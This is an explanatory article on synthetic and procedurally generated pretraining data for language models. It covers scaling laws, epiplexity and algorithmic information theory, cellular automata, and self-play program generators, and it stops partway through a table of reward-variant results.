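# Machine-generated training data and where language-model abilities come from

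## What pretraining data does and the ways to generate it

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which may be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. Developers build the model in stages. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, they adjust the network's weights over billions or trillions of tokens to improve its predictions. The text for this stage has mostly been written by people and comes from web pages, books and code repositories. During pretraining, the model learns grammar, factual recall, translation and some programming ability without separate training in any of them.

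Synthetic data is training data that a program or another model produces. Researchers are interested in it partly because human text is finite and larger models need more of it. They also use it to study what models learn. If training on strings of brackets makes a model better at predicting English, then some of what it would have learned from English is not specific to English, and researchers can use generated data to find out how much.

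### Predicting the next token

At each position in a training text, pretraining takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next and computes a loss of −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Nothing in this procedure is specific to language, and *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the same objective to sequences that describe coloured grids.

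Given the first two words of "The cat sits on the mat", a model might assign probability 1/8 to "sits", 1/4 to "on", 1/2 to "the" and 1/4 to "mat". With base-2 logarithms, the losses on these tokens are 3, 2, 1 and 2 bits, for a total of 8 bits and an average loss of 2 bits per token. (Most papers use natural logarithms, which give 1.39 nats.) Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, here 2² = 4, so the model does as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. The four words and the spaces before them take up 16 bytes, so the loss is also 0.5 bits per byte. Validation loss is the average loss on text held out from training.

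Bits per byte does not depend on how a developer splits text into tokens. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) uses it to put English, photographs and recorded speech on one scale. Percentage improvements are harder to compare because the literature quotes them for both loss and perplexity. A fall in loss from 3.00 to 2.97 nats is a 1% improvement in loss but a 3% improvement in perplexity.

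A low average loss is only a proxy for the abilities people want from a model. Researchers often test one of these abilities, in-context learning, separately. A model learns in context when it infers a task from examples in its prompt and applies it to a new case, with no change to its weights. For example, if the prompt shows a few strings, each followed by its reverse, the model reverses the next string.

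### How loss falls with more data

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses to a formula that most later work has adopted:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights), and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss an ideal predictor would still have because the text itself is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite sample for a finite number of steps. The scaling exponents α and β set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

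Doubling D multiplies the data term by 2^−β. The corrected fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) puts β at 0.366, so a doubling removes about 22% of the term. The effect on the whole loss depends on how large the term still is. With the constants from that fit, a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a loss of 2.53 nats, of which the data term makes up 0.36. Doubling the text brings the loss to 2.45 and lowers perplexity by about 8%. For a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size of Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla, the data term is only 0.075, and a doubling lowers perplexity by less than 2%.

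These figures are rough because estimates of β vary. The original value was 0.285, which Besiroglu and colleagues traced to an optimiser that stopped too early. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) refitted the formula to two large grids of training runs and got 0.24 and 0.31. They also found that its predictions are off by several percent when model size and data are badly out of balance, because it sums the effects of the two and ignores their interaction. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) favour replacing the two-variable formula with more flexible regression.

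Barkeshli and colleagues also trained small transformers (the standard language-model architecture) on random walks across a random graph, which are sequences where each item is a random neighbour of the one before. Human text contains power laws, such as its few very common words and long tail of rare ones, but this data contains none. Loss still fell as a power law in both model size and amount of data. A smooth scaling curve on a generated corpus is therefore weak evidence that the corpus resembles language.

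### Shared structure and contingent information

The formula has a single D, as if every token supplied the same thing. Cowsik and colleagues split it into two quantities, and the distinction behind the split is useful well beyond their own experiment. Consider this sentence, with its last word missing:

"The ambassadors of Kenya, Australia and Peru flew home to Nairobi, Canberra and …"

To put a high probability on "Lima", a model has to pair the two lists item by item, so that the third city goes with the third country. The links between paired items cross one another, as they do in the bracket string ([)], and a program can print endless examples of that pattern without any English. The pattern is an example of shared structure, which is a predictive regularity, such as copying, nesting or recursion, that appears in many unrelated sources of data. The model also needs to know that Peru's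 capital is Lima. This is contingent information, which the model can't learn from matching brackets because the fact could have been otherwise and somebody had to record it.

Along with encyclopedic facts, Cowsik and colleagues count a dataset's particular symbols as contingent information, including the spelling of "ambassador" and the rest of the English vocabulary. What counts as contingent also depends on context. If the article had said a paragraph earlier that Lima is the capital of Peru, the model could have copied the answer from there, using a skill made of shared structure instead of a memorised fact.

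Researchers disagree about how much of the value of human text comes from its structure and how much from its meaning. Lee and colleagues start from the strong hypothesis that text works as training data because of its structure, not its meaning. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) hope to teach the two separately, starting with symbol manipulation and adding knowledge afterwards. Nobody has a way to separate the two within a corpus, so the evidence has to come from training models on data that lacks one of them.

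### What the generator has already learned

Some generators are fixed algorithms. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) produce strings from 64 types of bracket by opening or closing a bracket at random, making sure that every bracket eventually closes. Jiang and colleagues add tasks such as sorting a random sequence, reversing it or deleting its duplicates. Lee and colleagues use cellular automata, grids of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its immediate neighbours. A small neural network with random weights that are never trained computes the update. Each sequence comes from a different random network, and the model being trained has to infer the rule from the earlier grids.

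A generator can also learn from scratch. In the self-play of Cowsik and colleagues, two networks, a generator and a learner, start from random weights. The generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language, a simulated machine runs them, and the learner trains on the bytes they output. The generator is rewarded when its output would move the learner's weights in the direction they have recently been moving. This favours patterns that extend what the learner is already picking up and gives little reward for pure noise.

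The output of both kinds of generator is abstract data. The contrast is with model-written text, which comes from a language model that has itself been through pretraining on human text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, tested two ways of making it. In rephrasing, a model with 7 billion parameters received a web page and rewrote it, either in clear encyclopedic prose or as questions and answers. For their synthetic textbooks the same model got only keywords from the web and a prompt asking for a chapter with explanations, examples and exercises. A rephrased page takes most of its facts from the source document, whereas a textbook chapter has to draw them from the generator's weights. (Terms vary between papers: Jiang and colleagues call the output of algorithms "procedural" and keep "synthetic" for the output of trained models.)

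Abstract data and model-written text provide different kinds of evidence about where abilities come from. When a learner improves at English after training on cellular automata, the data contained no English, so the natural explanation is structure that the two share. When a learner does well after training on synthetic textbooks, it may have picked up grammar and facts that the generator learned from human text. That result can still show that a learner gets more from human text after a model has reworked it, which is useful to developers, but it cannot show that the human text was unnecessary.

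Abstract data also carries some human influence, because a person who knows what language looks like has usually chosen its structure. Hu and colleagues chose bracket languages because linguists describe sentences as nested and crossing dependencies. Lee and colleagues discard automata whose output compresses too well, and they find that the best level of complexity differs between code and web text. Even Cowsik and colleagues, whose networks never train on natural data, used validation loss on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. These choices convey far less information than a trained model's weights, and they could not convey a fact such as the name of Peru's capital.

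### Two ways to score a synthetic phase

Most experiments with abstract data use it for pre-pretraining, a short training phase before ordinary pretraining on human text. Whether this phase "helps" depends on the comparison, and Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. In an additive comparison, both models train on the same amount of human text, and one also gets the synthetic phase. In a compute-matched comparison, both models have the same total compute budget, so the synthetic phase replaces some of the human text.

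Their smallest budget, 10^18 arithmetic operations, makes a convenient example. Training costs about 6ND operations, and with plentiful text the best model at this budget has about 180 million parameters, which leaves room for some 926 million tokens. Suppose 5% of the budget goes to synthetic data:

| | Synthetic tokens | Human-text tokens | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 926 million | 1.00 × 10^18 |
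| Additive | 46 million | 926 million | 1.05 × 10^18 |
| Compute-matched | 46 million | 880 million | 1.00 × 10^18 |

The token counts are approximate because Stern and colleagues fix the share of compute, and a token of abstract data may not require the same amount of compute as a token of text.

A synthetic phase can improve a model in the additive comparison and still fall short in the compute-matched one. Using the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, giving up 46 million tokens of human text at this scale raises the loss by about 0.02 nats, or 2% in perplexity. If the synthetic phase that replaces those tokens lowers the final loss by only 0.01 nats, the model ends up about 0.01 nats worse than if it had trained on human text alone. The additive result helps show whether abstract data can teach a model anything useful, but the compute-matched result is more relevant to a developer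 deciding whether to use it.

Another weakness of an additive gain is that any extra training might produce one, so Hu and colleagues also ran the preliminary phase on random strings and on additional human text. The human-text control usually runs as a separate phase, after which the learning rate warms up again and the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) starts afresh. Stern and colleagues found that resetting the optimiser worsened the control's final loss, so they ran theirs as one continuous training run. Because of the reset, earlier comparisons with human text may have overstated the benefit of the abstract data.

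Other papers instead hold the final loss fixed and count the training needed to reach it. In an illustration by Hu and colleagues, a model needs either 10,000 steps on human text alone or 500 steps on brackets followed by 6,000 on human text. Each bracket step replaces eight steps of human text, and the total falls by 35%. Jiang and colleagues call their version of this the substitutive setting.

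All of these designs assume a continuing supply of fresh text for the baseline. Once that runs out, the alternative to training on synthetic text is to repeat the same text. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) tests this case with a budget of 200 billion training tokens but only 10 billion tokens of data, which its baseline repeats 20 times. Another run, the "oracle", has unlimited access to new text, and the gap between it and the baseline measures how much the missing human text would have helped.

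## Theory: whether computation can add information to data

Two standard theorems about information are correct but leave out how much computation a learner needs to use its data. One comes from Claude Shannon's information theory, which deals with probabilities, and the other from algorithmic information theory, which deals with the lengths of computer programs. Both seem to rule out any benefit from generated data. Researchers working on the theory of synthetic data have recently tried to account for the computation these theorems omit.

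### The argument that generated data adds nothing

In Shannon's theory, the entropy H(X) of a random quantity X is the average of log₂ 1/P(X), which is roughly the number of bits it takes to record its value. The mutual information I(X;W) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about W. Suppose W is a set of facts about the world, X is a collection of web pages by people who knew some of those facts, and Y is a synthetic corpus that a program produces from X alone. The data processing inequality then applies:

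I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

The program can reword the pages, combine them or add random noise, but Y can't carry more information about W than X did. If the program is deterministic, its output can't have more entropy than its input either.

Entropy needs a probability distribution, so it is no help with a single fixed string. Kolmogorov complexity fills that gap. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string x and stops, and changing the programming language shifts it by at most a constant. A million coin flips almost always have a complexity of about a million bits. The first million binary digits of π have a very low one, because a short program computes them. For any computable transformation f,

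K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

This holds because a program can print f(x) by running the shortest program for x and feeding its output to the shortest program for f. The constant c covers the length of the code that joins the two programs.

Elementary cellular automata make the problem concrete. Each is a row of cells, all 0 or 1, that changes in steps, and a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so eight bits, one outcome per pattern, specify a whole rule. Under rule 54, a cell flips if at least one neighbour is 1 and otherwise stays as it is. Starting from a single 1, the first four rows are:

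```
00010000
00111000
01000100
11101110
```

A cellular automaton with a row of 64 cells produces 64 million bits in a million steps. Reproducing them requires the rule (8 bits), the starting row (64 bits), the number of steps (about 20 bits) and a simulator of fixed size. For a run of any length, the output's complexity is therefore at most about 72 bits, plus a constant for the simulator and the bits needed to state the run length. By this measure, the entire output contains almost nothing for a model to learn.

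Predicting the output can still be hard. Suppose a model is given one row and has to predict the row 48 steps later. A cell's influence spreads one place in each direction per step, so after 48 steps a cell can depend on the entire row. A model with enough computation can apply the rule 48 times, but a model with less needs shortcuts. Rule 54 produces gliders, small patterns that travel along the row, and a model that can recognise them and work out the results of their collisions can predict much of the later row without simulating every step. The gliders' behaviour follows from the eight-bit rule, but it takes a lot of work to derive.

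The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* has a similar example from mathematics. A short program can try all possible strings in turn and list every theorem that passes the proof checker Lean, so the whole collection contains very little structure by the classical measure.

### Prediction with unlimited computation

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked out how to predict data with no limit on computation. His prior gives every program p a weight of 2^−|p|, where |p| is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The prior probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

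M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|

To predict the next bit, the method compares M for x followed by 0 with M for x followed by 1.

This works for any sequence that a program can print. If a program of K bits prints the sequence, that program alone contributes 2^−K to the sum at every point, so the predictor's total loss over the whole sequence is at most K bits. On the 64 million bits from rule 54, guessing at random would lose 64 million bits, while Solomonoff's method would lose only about 72 bits plus a constant. Similarly, for random sources, the extra loss compared with knowing the true probabilities is at most about the number of bits needed to describe them.

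No computer can carry out the method exactly, because the sum covers all programs and no algorithm can identify in general which ones will run forever without printing anything more. Running more programs for longer gives a better approximation, but nobody can calculate the remaining error. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior (2002) is computable because it also penalises programs for their running time, though its predictions are worse.

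Solomonoff's predictor would gain almost nothing from pretraining on abstract data, since its sum already includes every program that could have generated the data. A neural network starts without those programs and has to learn substitutes for them. The value of generated data therefore depends on how much computation the learner can use.

### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of information for a learner with limited compute. They start from three classical results that seem to conflict with practice:

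- Deterministic processing can't increase information, yet simulators and self-play produce data that models learn from.
- The information in a dataset doesn't depend on reading order, yet language models predict English better from left to right than in reverse.
- The best possible model of a dataset is the process that generated it, so training should at most recover that process. Yet a model of a simple automaton can learn about gliders, which appear nowhere in the rule.

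Their definition builds on minimum description length, an older principle for choosing between models. One way to send someone a dataset X is to send a program P that assigns probabilities to possible datasets, followed by X in a code based on those probabilities. The expected length of the message is |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]. Finzi and colleagues allow only programs that run within a time limit T. If P* is the program that gives the shortest message, then

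S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

S_T is the epiplexity, the amount of structure worth writing into the program. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part that stays unpredictable to anyone limited to that much compute. A string of alternating 0s and 1s has little of either, while a million coin flips have about a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. A 1,000-bit description of gliders belongs in P* only if it shortens the rest of the message by more than 1,000 bits. It is more likely to do so when the dataset is larger, so epiplexity usually grows with dataset size.

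Finzi and colleagues use this definition to prove that computation creates one kind of information. A cryptographic pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long string that no polynomial-time program can distinguish from coin flips. If the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million, the output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, but its time-bounded entropy is close to a million. All of this new information is noise, though, and a model can't learn anything useful from it.

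Their proofs about structure are much weaker. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they show that some datasets have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size. For a trillion bits of data, that guarantees epiplexity on the order of 40 bits. They also conjecture that a short program can generate data whose epiplexity far exceeds the program's length, and they support this with experiments.

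The measure also depends on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to simulated markets, notes that the epiplexity of the simulated data can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's source code. The code would be less useful to a learner without enough compute to run it.

### Estimating epiplexity from a loss curve

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as a stand-in. Counting every stored weight would exaggerate how much a network has learned, so they estimate it from the training run. For each new batch, they take the loss at that point in training and subtract the loss the finished model would have:

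S ≈ Σ (loss at step i − loss of the final model)

The estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If encoding five successive batches takes 8, 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits during training, and would take 2 bits each with the final model, the estimate is 6 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 10 bits. The area is zero for pure noise, because the loss never falls, and small for a trivial pattern, because the loss falls at once.

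The loss-curve method is not rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, which doesn't give a bound on the difference, and it doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit. Finzi and colleagues therefore also use a stricter method, in which they train a student model on samples from a teacher and count the bits needed to specify those samples. The stricter method is usually 2 to 10 times slower. The loss-curve estimates tend to be several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets similarly.

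*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) points out that epiplexity is a static quantity that doesn't depend on how learning is carried out. Estimates of it, however, depend on the network and optimiser used. A badly tuned run that learns slowly can have a larger area under its loss curve, so Finzi and colleagues search over model sizes and training settings for the shortest total message.

### What models learn from simple rules

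For their experiment on cellular automata, Finzi and colleagues trained transformers of various sizes to predict a 64-cell row 48 steps ahead. They then estimated both quantities for 100 million tokens of output from each of three rules:

| Rule | Next state of a cell | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Falls quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
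| 30 | Its left neighbour's state, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Does not fall | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Its own state, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Keeps falling as compute grows | Medium | High |

Rule 15 is easy because 48 steps shift the row 48 places (the flips cancel out), so the model only has to copy from a fixed distance. All three rules can be written in eight bits and run for the same number of steps. A generator's length and the compute used to run it are therefore poor guides to how much a model can learn from its output.

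Another experiment with rule 54 shows how much the answer depends on the learner's compute budget. Some models predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly, while others wrote out every fourth row along the way. At small budgets the direct models did better, and the estimated epiplexity rose with compute. Past a certain budget, the models that wrote out intermediate rows did better, and the estimate dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think these models had learned the simple rule itself and no longer needed many shortcuts. They don't expect this to happen with natural data at realistic budgets.

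A model may also need an ability that the generator never uses. Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of 512 symbols from random tables of the probabilities that each of eight symbols would follow another. They gave the model the table with the entries for some symbols missing. To predict well, the model had to look up the probabilities it had and estimate the others from the sequence so far, which is a form of in-context learning. The generator had the whole table, so it didn't need to estimate anything. The models came close to the lowest possible loss, and epiplexity was highest when they had to combine both methods.

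Such inference can require an impractical amount of compute. When the researchers hid h bits of the starting row of a rule 30 automaton, the compute needed to reach the lowest possible loss grew exponentially with h.

### AlphaZero

The main real-world case in the paper is AlphaZero, a 2018 system that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, with no human games. A few hundred bytes can encode the rules of chess, and the training algorithm is also short. The resulting network has tens of millions of parameters, but it contains little information in Kolmogorov's sense, because the rules, the algorithm and the random seeds are enough to reproduce it.

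Perfect play also has a short description, the minimax algorithm, which examines every possible continuation and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. Its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board, so a player with realistic limits on computation needs other knowledge, such as the value of a bishop in a given position or the signs that an attack will work. Finzi and colleagues argue that AlphaZero's computation produced this knowledge, just as running rule 54 produces gliders.

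AlphaZero is a good example of learning from rules alone, but the paper doesn't estimate its epiplexity. Its parameter count is a poor substitute, because networks often contain much less information than their weights take up on disk. Chess also has exact rules that determine who won each game, which gives self-play a reliable signal to learn from, while most subjects people write about have no such rules.

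### The same chess games in two orders

Finzi and colleagues also used chess to test whether the order of data matters. They trained models with 1 million to 160 million parameters on 5 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess. One version of the data listed each game's moves and then the final board, while the other put the board first. Working out the board from the moves is mechanical, but inferring the moves from the board is much harder.

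The board-first version had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, although the difference disappeared at small compute budgets. The researchers then fine-tuned 10-million-parameter models on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. Models pretrained on the two orders did equally well on chess puzzles, but the board-first model was clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much, even though its pretraining data had been harder to predict.

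Finzi and colleagues attribute the advantage to a richer understanding of the board. A simpler possible explanation is that the evaluation task had the same format as the board-first model's pretraining data, with the board first and the required output after it. The puzzles consisted of move sequences, and the board-first model had no advantage on them.

### Text compared with images

Finzi and colleagues compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images (generated by an image model), with a compute limit of 6 × 10^18 operations. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least. The images contained the most information in total, but more than 99% of it was unpredictable detail in individual pixels.

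They extended the comparison to larger datasets using published scaling laws. In the formula from the previous section, the data term is B/D^β. For a very large model that trains on D tokens, the area above the final loss is

S ≈ β/(1−β) · B · D^(1−β)

With the text constants from the original fit by Hoffmann and colleagues, a trillion tokens of text come to about 62 billion nats, or 11 gigabytes, which is around 3% of the total information. The same formula gives about 3.5 billion nats for 32 × 32 pixel images. The corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues would lower the text figure to about 49 billion nats, which is still 14 times the image figure.

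The gap fits the fact that text pretraining has given models broader abilities than image pretraining. However, the result depends on how the data is encoded. The images' estimated epiplexity rose considerably when they were converted into a smaller set of learned tokens, so a better encoding of images might narrow the gap.

### Whether epiplexity predicts transfer

High epiplexity means that a model has a lot to learn from a dataset, but, as Finzi and colleagues state, what it learns may be irrelevant to a given task. Their evidence that epiplexity tracks transfer in language models came from ADO, a method that favours parts of a corpus on which loss is falling quickly. On the Pile, a large mixed corpus, ADO chose data with higher epiplexity than ordinary sampling did, and models trained on that data did better on later tests.

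A follow-up that shares two authors with the original paper makes this result harder to interpret. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) found that training only on the Pile's largest source of web pages beat ADO. The methods they compared on the Pile differed mainly in how they sampled that source, so the benefit may have little to do with epiplexity itself.

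Su and colleagues also tested the link directly by training a separate model on each of five parts of the Pile. Epiplexity and average accuracy on seven language tests correlated at 0.88, but with only five models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.99. They then used predicted gains in epiplexity to choose data from a more balanced corpus. Models with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 43.3% accuracy with this method, against 42.8% with ADO and 42.2% with no selection. At 124 million parameters, the method and ADO were practically tied.

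Their attempt to generate data is more relevant to the question here. They started with two copies of GPT-2, an early language model that had already been through pretraining, and rewarded one for writing text that raised the other's estimated epiplexity. The learner's average score on a set of language-understanding tasks rose from 73.9 to 76.7. But text from an unchanged copy of GPT-2 raised it to 76.0, so most of the gain didn't depend on the reward. When both networks started from random weights, the score barely moved. (Su and colleagues also cite work that uses epiplexity to diagnose self-play.)

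The evidence is somewhat better for abstract data. *PRECOCIAL* (2026), a study that searches for programs whose output makes good pretraining data, measured epiplexity with a network of only 690,000 parameters. Across programs from several sources, higher epiplexity went with lower perplexity on Wikipedia text after fine-tuning, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Time-bounded entropy had almost no predictive value. Epiplexity was less reliable within a single search. In two of three searches, a program from an earlier round had higher epiplexity than the final program, but the final program led to better results.

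*Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) proves that two representations can get identical scores on a fast approximation to epiplexity for training image models, even though one allows perfect classification and the other is no better than chance. The proof doesn't cover epiplexity itself, but it illustrates the same problem, that a measure of how much structure a model has absorbed doesn't identify which structure it is. For now, epiplexity looks useful for ruling out trivial or random data, but much less useful for choosing between two promising generators.

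### What computation cannot supply

Epiplexity also counts contingent information together with shared structure. If a corpus mentions the capital of Peru often enough, storing the fact shortens the message, so the fact becomes part of P* along with grammar and copying. The high figure for web text therefore includes an unknown amount of memorised fact, and can't be used to determine how much of the value of human text a program could replace.

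The data processing inequality still holds for contingent facts. If a generator and its inputs are independent of some fact W, their mutual information with W is zero, and further computation cannot raise it. For example, AlphaZero could learn from self-play that an opening is sound, but not that people call it the Ruy Lopez.

Finzi and colleagues suggest that synthetic data could in principle replace all natural data, if a large enough computer could simulate the processes that produce natural data. The simulation would need the right starting conditions as well as the laws of physics. With the laws alone, it might produce a world with plausible countries, but it couldn't show which possible world is ours.

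## Experiments that use no natural data at all

The most direct way to find out what a model can learn from computation is to train it on generated data alone and then measure its loss on text, photographs or recorded sound. Researchers call this a zero-shot test because the model's weights stay fixed while it processes the natural data. A model trained without English won't have learned that "u" usually follows "q", but it may have learned that symbols which are common early in a sequence tend to stay common, or that whatever followed a string the first two times will probably follow it a third time.

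Three projects since 2024 have taken this approach, each building on the one before. The first tested its models only on artificial tasks, and the other two tested theirs on natural data.

### Random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to train networks that approximate Solomonoff's predictor, the incomputable ideal that weights every program by its length. They relied on the fact that when each training sequence comes from a randomly chosen source, a predictor minimizes its average loss by averaging the sources' predictions, with more weight on sources that better fit the sequence so far. For example, suppose the sources are coins whose chances of landing heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After seven heads and three tails, the best estimate for the next flip is 8/12, or 67% heads. A network trained on many such sequences learns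 to output roughly this number without being given the rule.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) explains in-context learning in large language models the same way. On this account, a network trained on varied data must learn to infer from the prompt which kind of source it is dealing with. The paper adds that tests of current models have found systematic departures from exact averaging, as the theory would predict for networks with limited size and training.

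Grau-Moya and colleagues replaced the coins with random programs written in a language of seven instructions. The instructions move along a tape of memory cells, raise or lower a cell's value by one, jump, or print. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps and printed up to 256 symbols. The team trained five types of network on about 64 million sequences each. These included transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward.

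Larger networks predicted the programs' output better. The transformers became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The LSTMs transferred best to sequences from random Markov models, in which the next symbol depends only on the last few. The team didn't test on natural data, and they acknowledged that random programs may give little probability to the tasks people care about.

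Random sampling is also wasteful. The team raised the share of "interesting" programs 137-fold by making some instructions more likely to follow certain others. They proved that the ideal predictor remains universal after such changes under mild conditions, chiefly that every program can still be sampled.

That guarantee applies to a perfect predictor. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) show that it is much weaker for an imperfect one. Suppose a network's expected loss on whole sequences from the training distribution is within 0.001 bits of the ideal, and a source has about a one-in-a-million chance (2^−20) of coming up in training. The ideal predictor's total squared error on that source is at most on the order of 20. The network's upper limit is on the order of 0.001 × 2^20, or about 1,000, and Li and Teng prove that errors of this size can occur. The extra error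 is still tiny when averaged over the training distribution.

English is surely a rare source among short random programs, so this may be one reason why a fixed program distribution prepares a network badly for it. (A low loss also doesn't prove that a network has learned anything like Solomonoff's method, as *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out, since simpler statistical predictors can achieve one too.)

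### Noise passed through random networks

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, used a different generator and tested it on real text. The process starts with a store of 512-character sequences, half pure noise and half a single character repeated. At each step, a small LSTM with new random weights reads some of these sequences and writes new ones to replace them. Over time a sequence can pass through several unrelated networks, each of which adds some regularity. Each step also resets a few sequences to noise, so the store always contains sequences that have passed through different numbers of networks.

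Bloem proved that enough passes can in principle imitate any fixed number of steps of a universal computer. But the guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of passes, so it has little bearing on the experiment.

Bloem trained the transformers on about 20 million of these sequences (some 10 billion characters), then tested them on Wikipedia, a German book and JavaScript code. He compared them with a Markov model that predicted each character from what had followed the last few characters earlier in the same 512-character window. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character. The transformers did much better than that and clearly beat the Markov model on the real data. Larger transformers did better than small ones.

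A table built from 512 characters is a weak baseline, but the comparison is fair because neither predictor had any knowledge of English or German. The result means that the transformers had learned a better general method for picking up patterns from context. But the method was far from universal. The Markov model still did better on most of the simple artificial tests, and the transformers failed to solve one in which six random bits are followed by the same bits in reverse.

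Bloem also generated data with the random programs of Grau-Moya and colleagues, using larger limits on time and memory, but the random LSTMs gave better results for a similar generation time. This may be because graphics processors run LSTMs efficiently, so each sequence gets more computation, or because the patterns LSTMs tend to produce happen to suit language. If the second explanation is right, a generator's ability to produce every pattern in principle may matter less than how often it produces patterns that suit language.

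### One round of self-play

In both projects the generator stayed the same throughout training. Cowsik and colleagues trained the generator as well, so that it could learn which programs were useful to the learner at each stage.

Their language has eight basic instructions, which move left or right along a tape, add or subtract 1, start or end a loop, read a random byte, and print. For example, the program `+[.++]` sets a cell to 1, then repeatedly prints the cell and adds 2, which gives 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Values wrap around after 255. The researchers also added ten shortcuts for common patterns, such as clearing a cell. Every string of instructions runs, because the machine ignores unmatched brackets and the tape is circular.

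A round of training has four steps:

1. The generator writes new programs. The system adds mutated copies of successful earlier programs and a random selection of old ones.
2. The simulated machine runs each program with fresh random input and records the bytes it prints.
3. The learner makes one update to reduce its loss on those bytes. It never sees the programs themselves.
4. Each program receives a reward, and the generator's weights change to make high-reward programs more likely.

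Choosing the reward is the hard part. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs whose output the learner found difficult, as some earlier self-play systems did. This fails because of programs like `+[>,.<]`, which reads and prints random bytes forever. No learner can get its loss on that output below 8 bits per byte, so the generator could keep earning a high reward by writing only this program.

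Their solution compares each program with what the learner has managed to learn so far:

r = |∇L(y) · P(θ_past − θ_now)|

Here ∇L(y) is the gradient of the learner's loss on the program's output y, which gives how strongly and in which direction that output would change each weight. θ_now denotes the learner's current weights, and θ_past denotes its weights halfway through its training so far. P rescales each weight in the same way as the learner's optimiser.

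Suppose a learner has only two weights, and P is ignored. Since the halfway point, the first weight has risen by 0.3 and the second has stayed the same. If a program's output would push the first weight up with a strength of 2, the program's reward is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. A program whose output pushes only the second weight gets no reward, however strong the push. If the learner has already mastered a program's output, the push on the first weight might be only 0.01, for a reward of 0.003. Random bytes push in a different direction each time, so they shouldn't line up with the change that has built up since the halfway point.

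The vertical bars complicate this explanation because they make negative values positive. A program that would push the first weight *down* with a strength of 2 also gets 0.6, even though it would undo recent learning. Cowsik and colleagues say they chose the formula after trying several at small scale.

Because the networks can forget earlier patterns, the system replays old programs at random, with new random input. To keep the generator from getting stuck on one kind of program, the system also sorts successful programs into as many as 36 groups by length and depth of nested loops, and keeps the best eight in each. It then picks a group at random, takes a program from it, and mutates it by changing, inserting or deleting one instruction. Stored rewards shrink by 3% a round, so newer programs can displace old ones that no longer help the learner much.

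### How much the reward contributes

Cowsik and colleagues tested variants of the reward with learners of 1 million parameters. These are the losses on natural data, in bits per byte:

| Reward | Web text | C code | Melodies | 8-bit speech | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 5.34 | 4.16 | 2.20 | 2.27 | 5.96 |
| Without the absolute value | 5.06 | 4.10 | 2.21 | 2.45 | 6.14 |
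| Shuffled among programs | 5.96 | 4.79 | 3.26 | 2.91 | 7.14 |
| Actual fall in loss | 7.40 | 6.37 | 4.14 | 3.67 | 7.59 |
| None (random programs only) | 7.75 | 7.92 | 7.09 | 3.93 | 7.83 |

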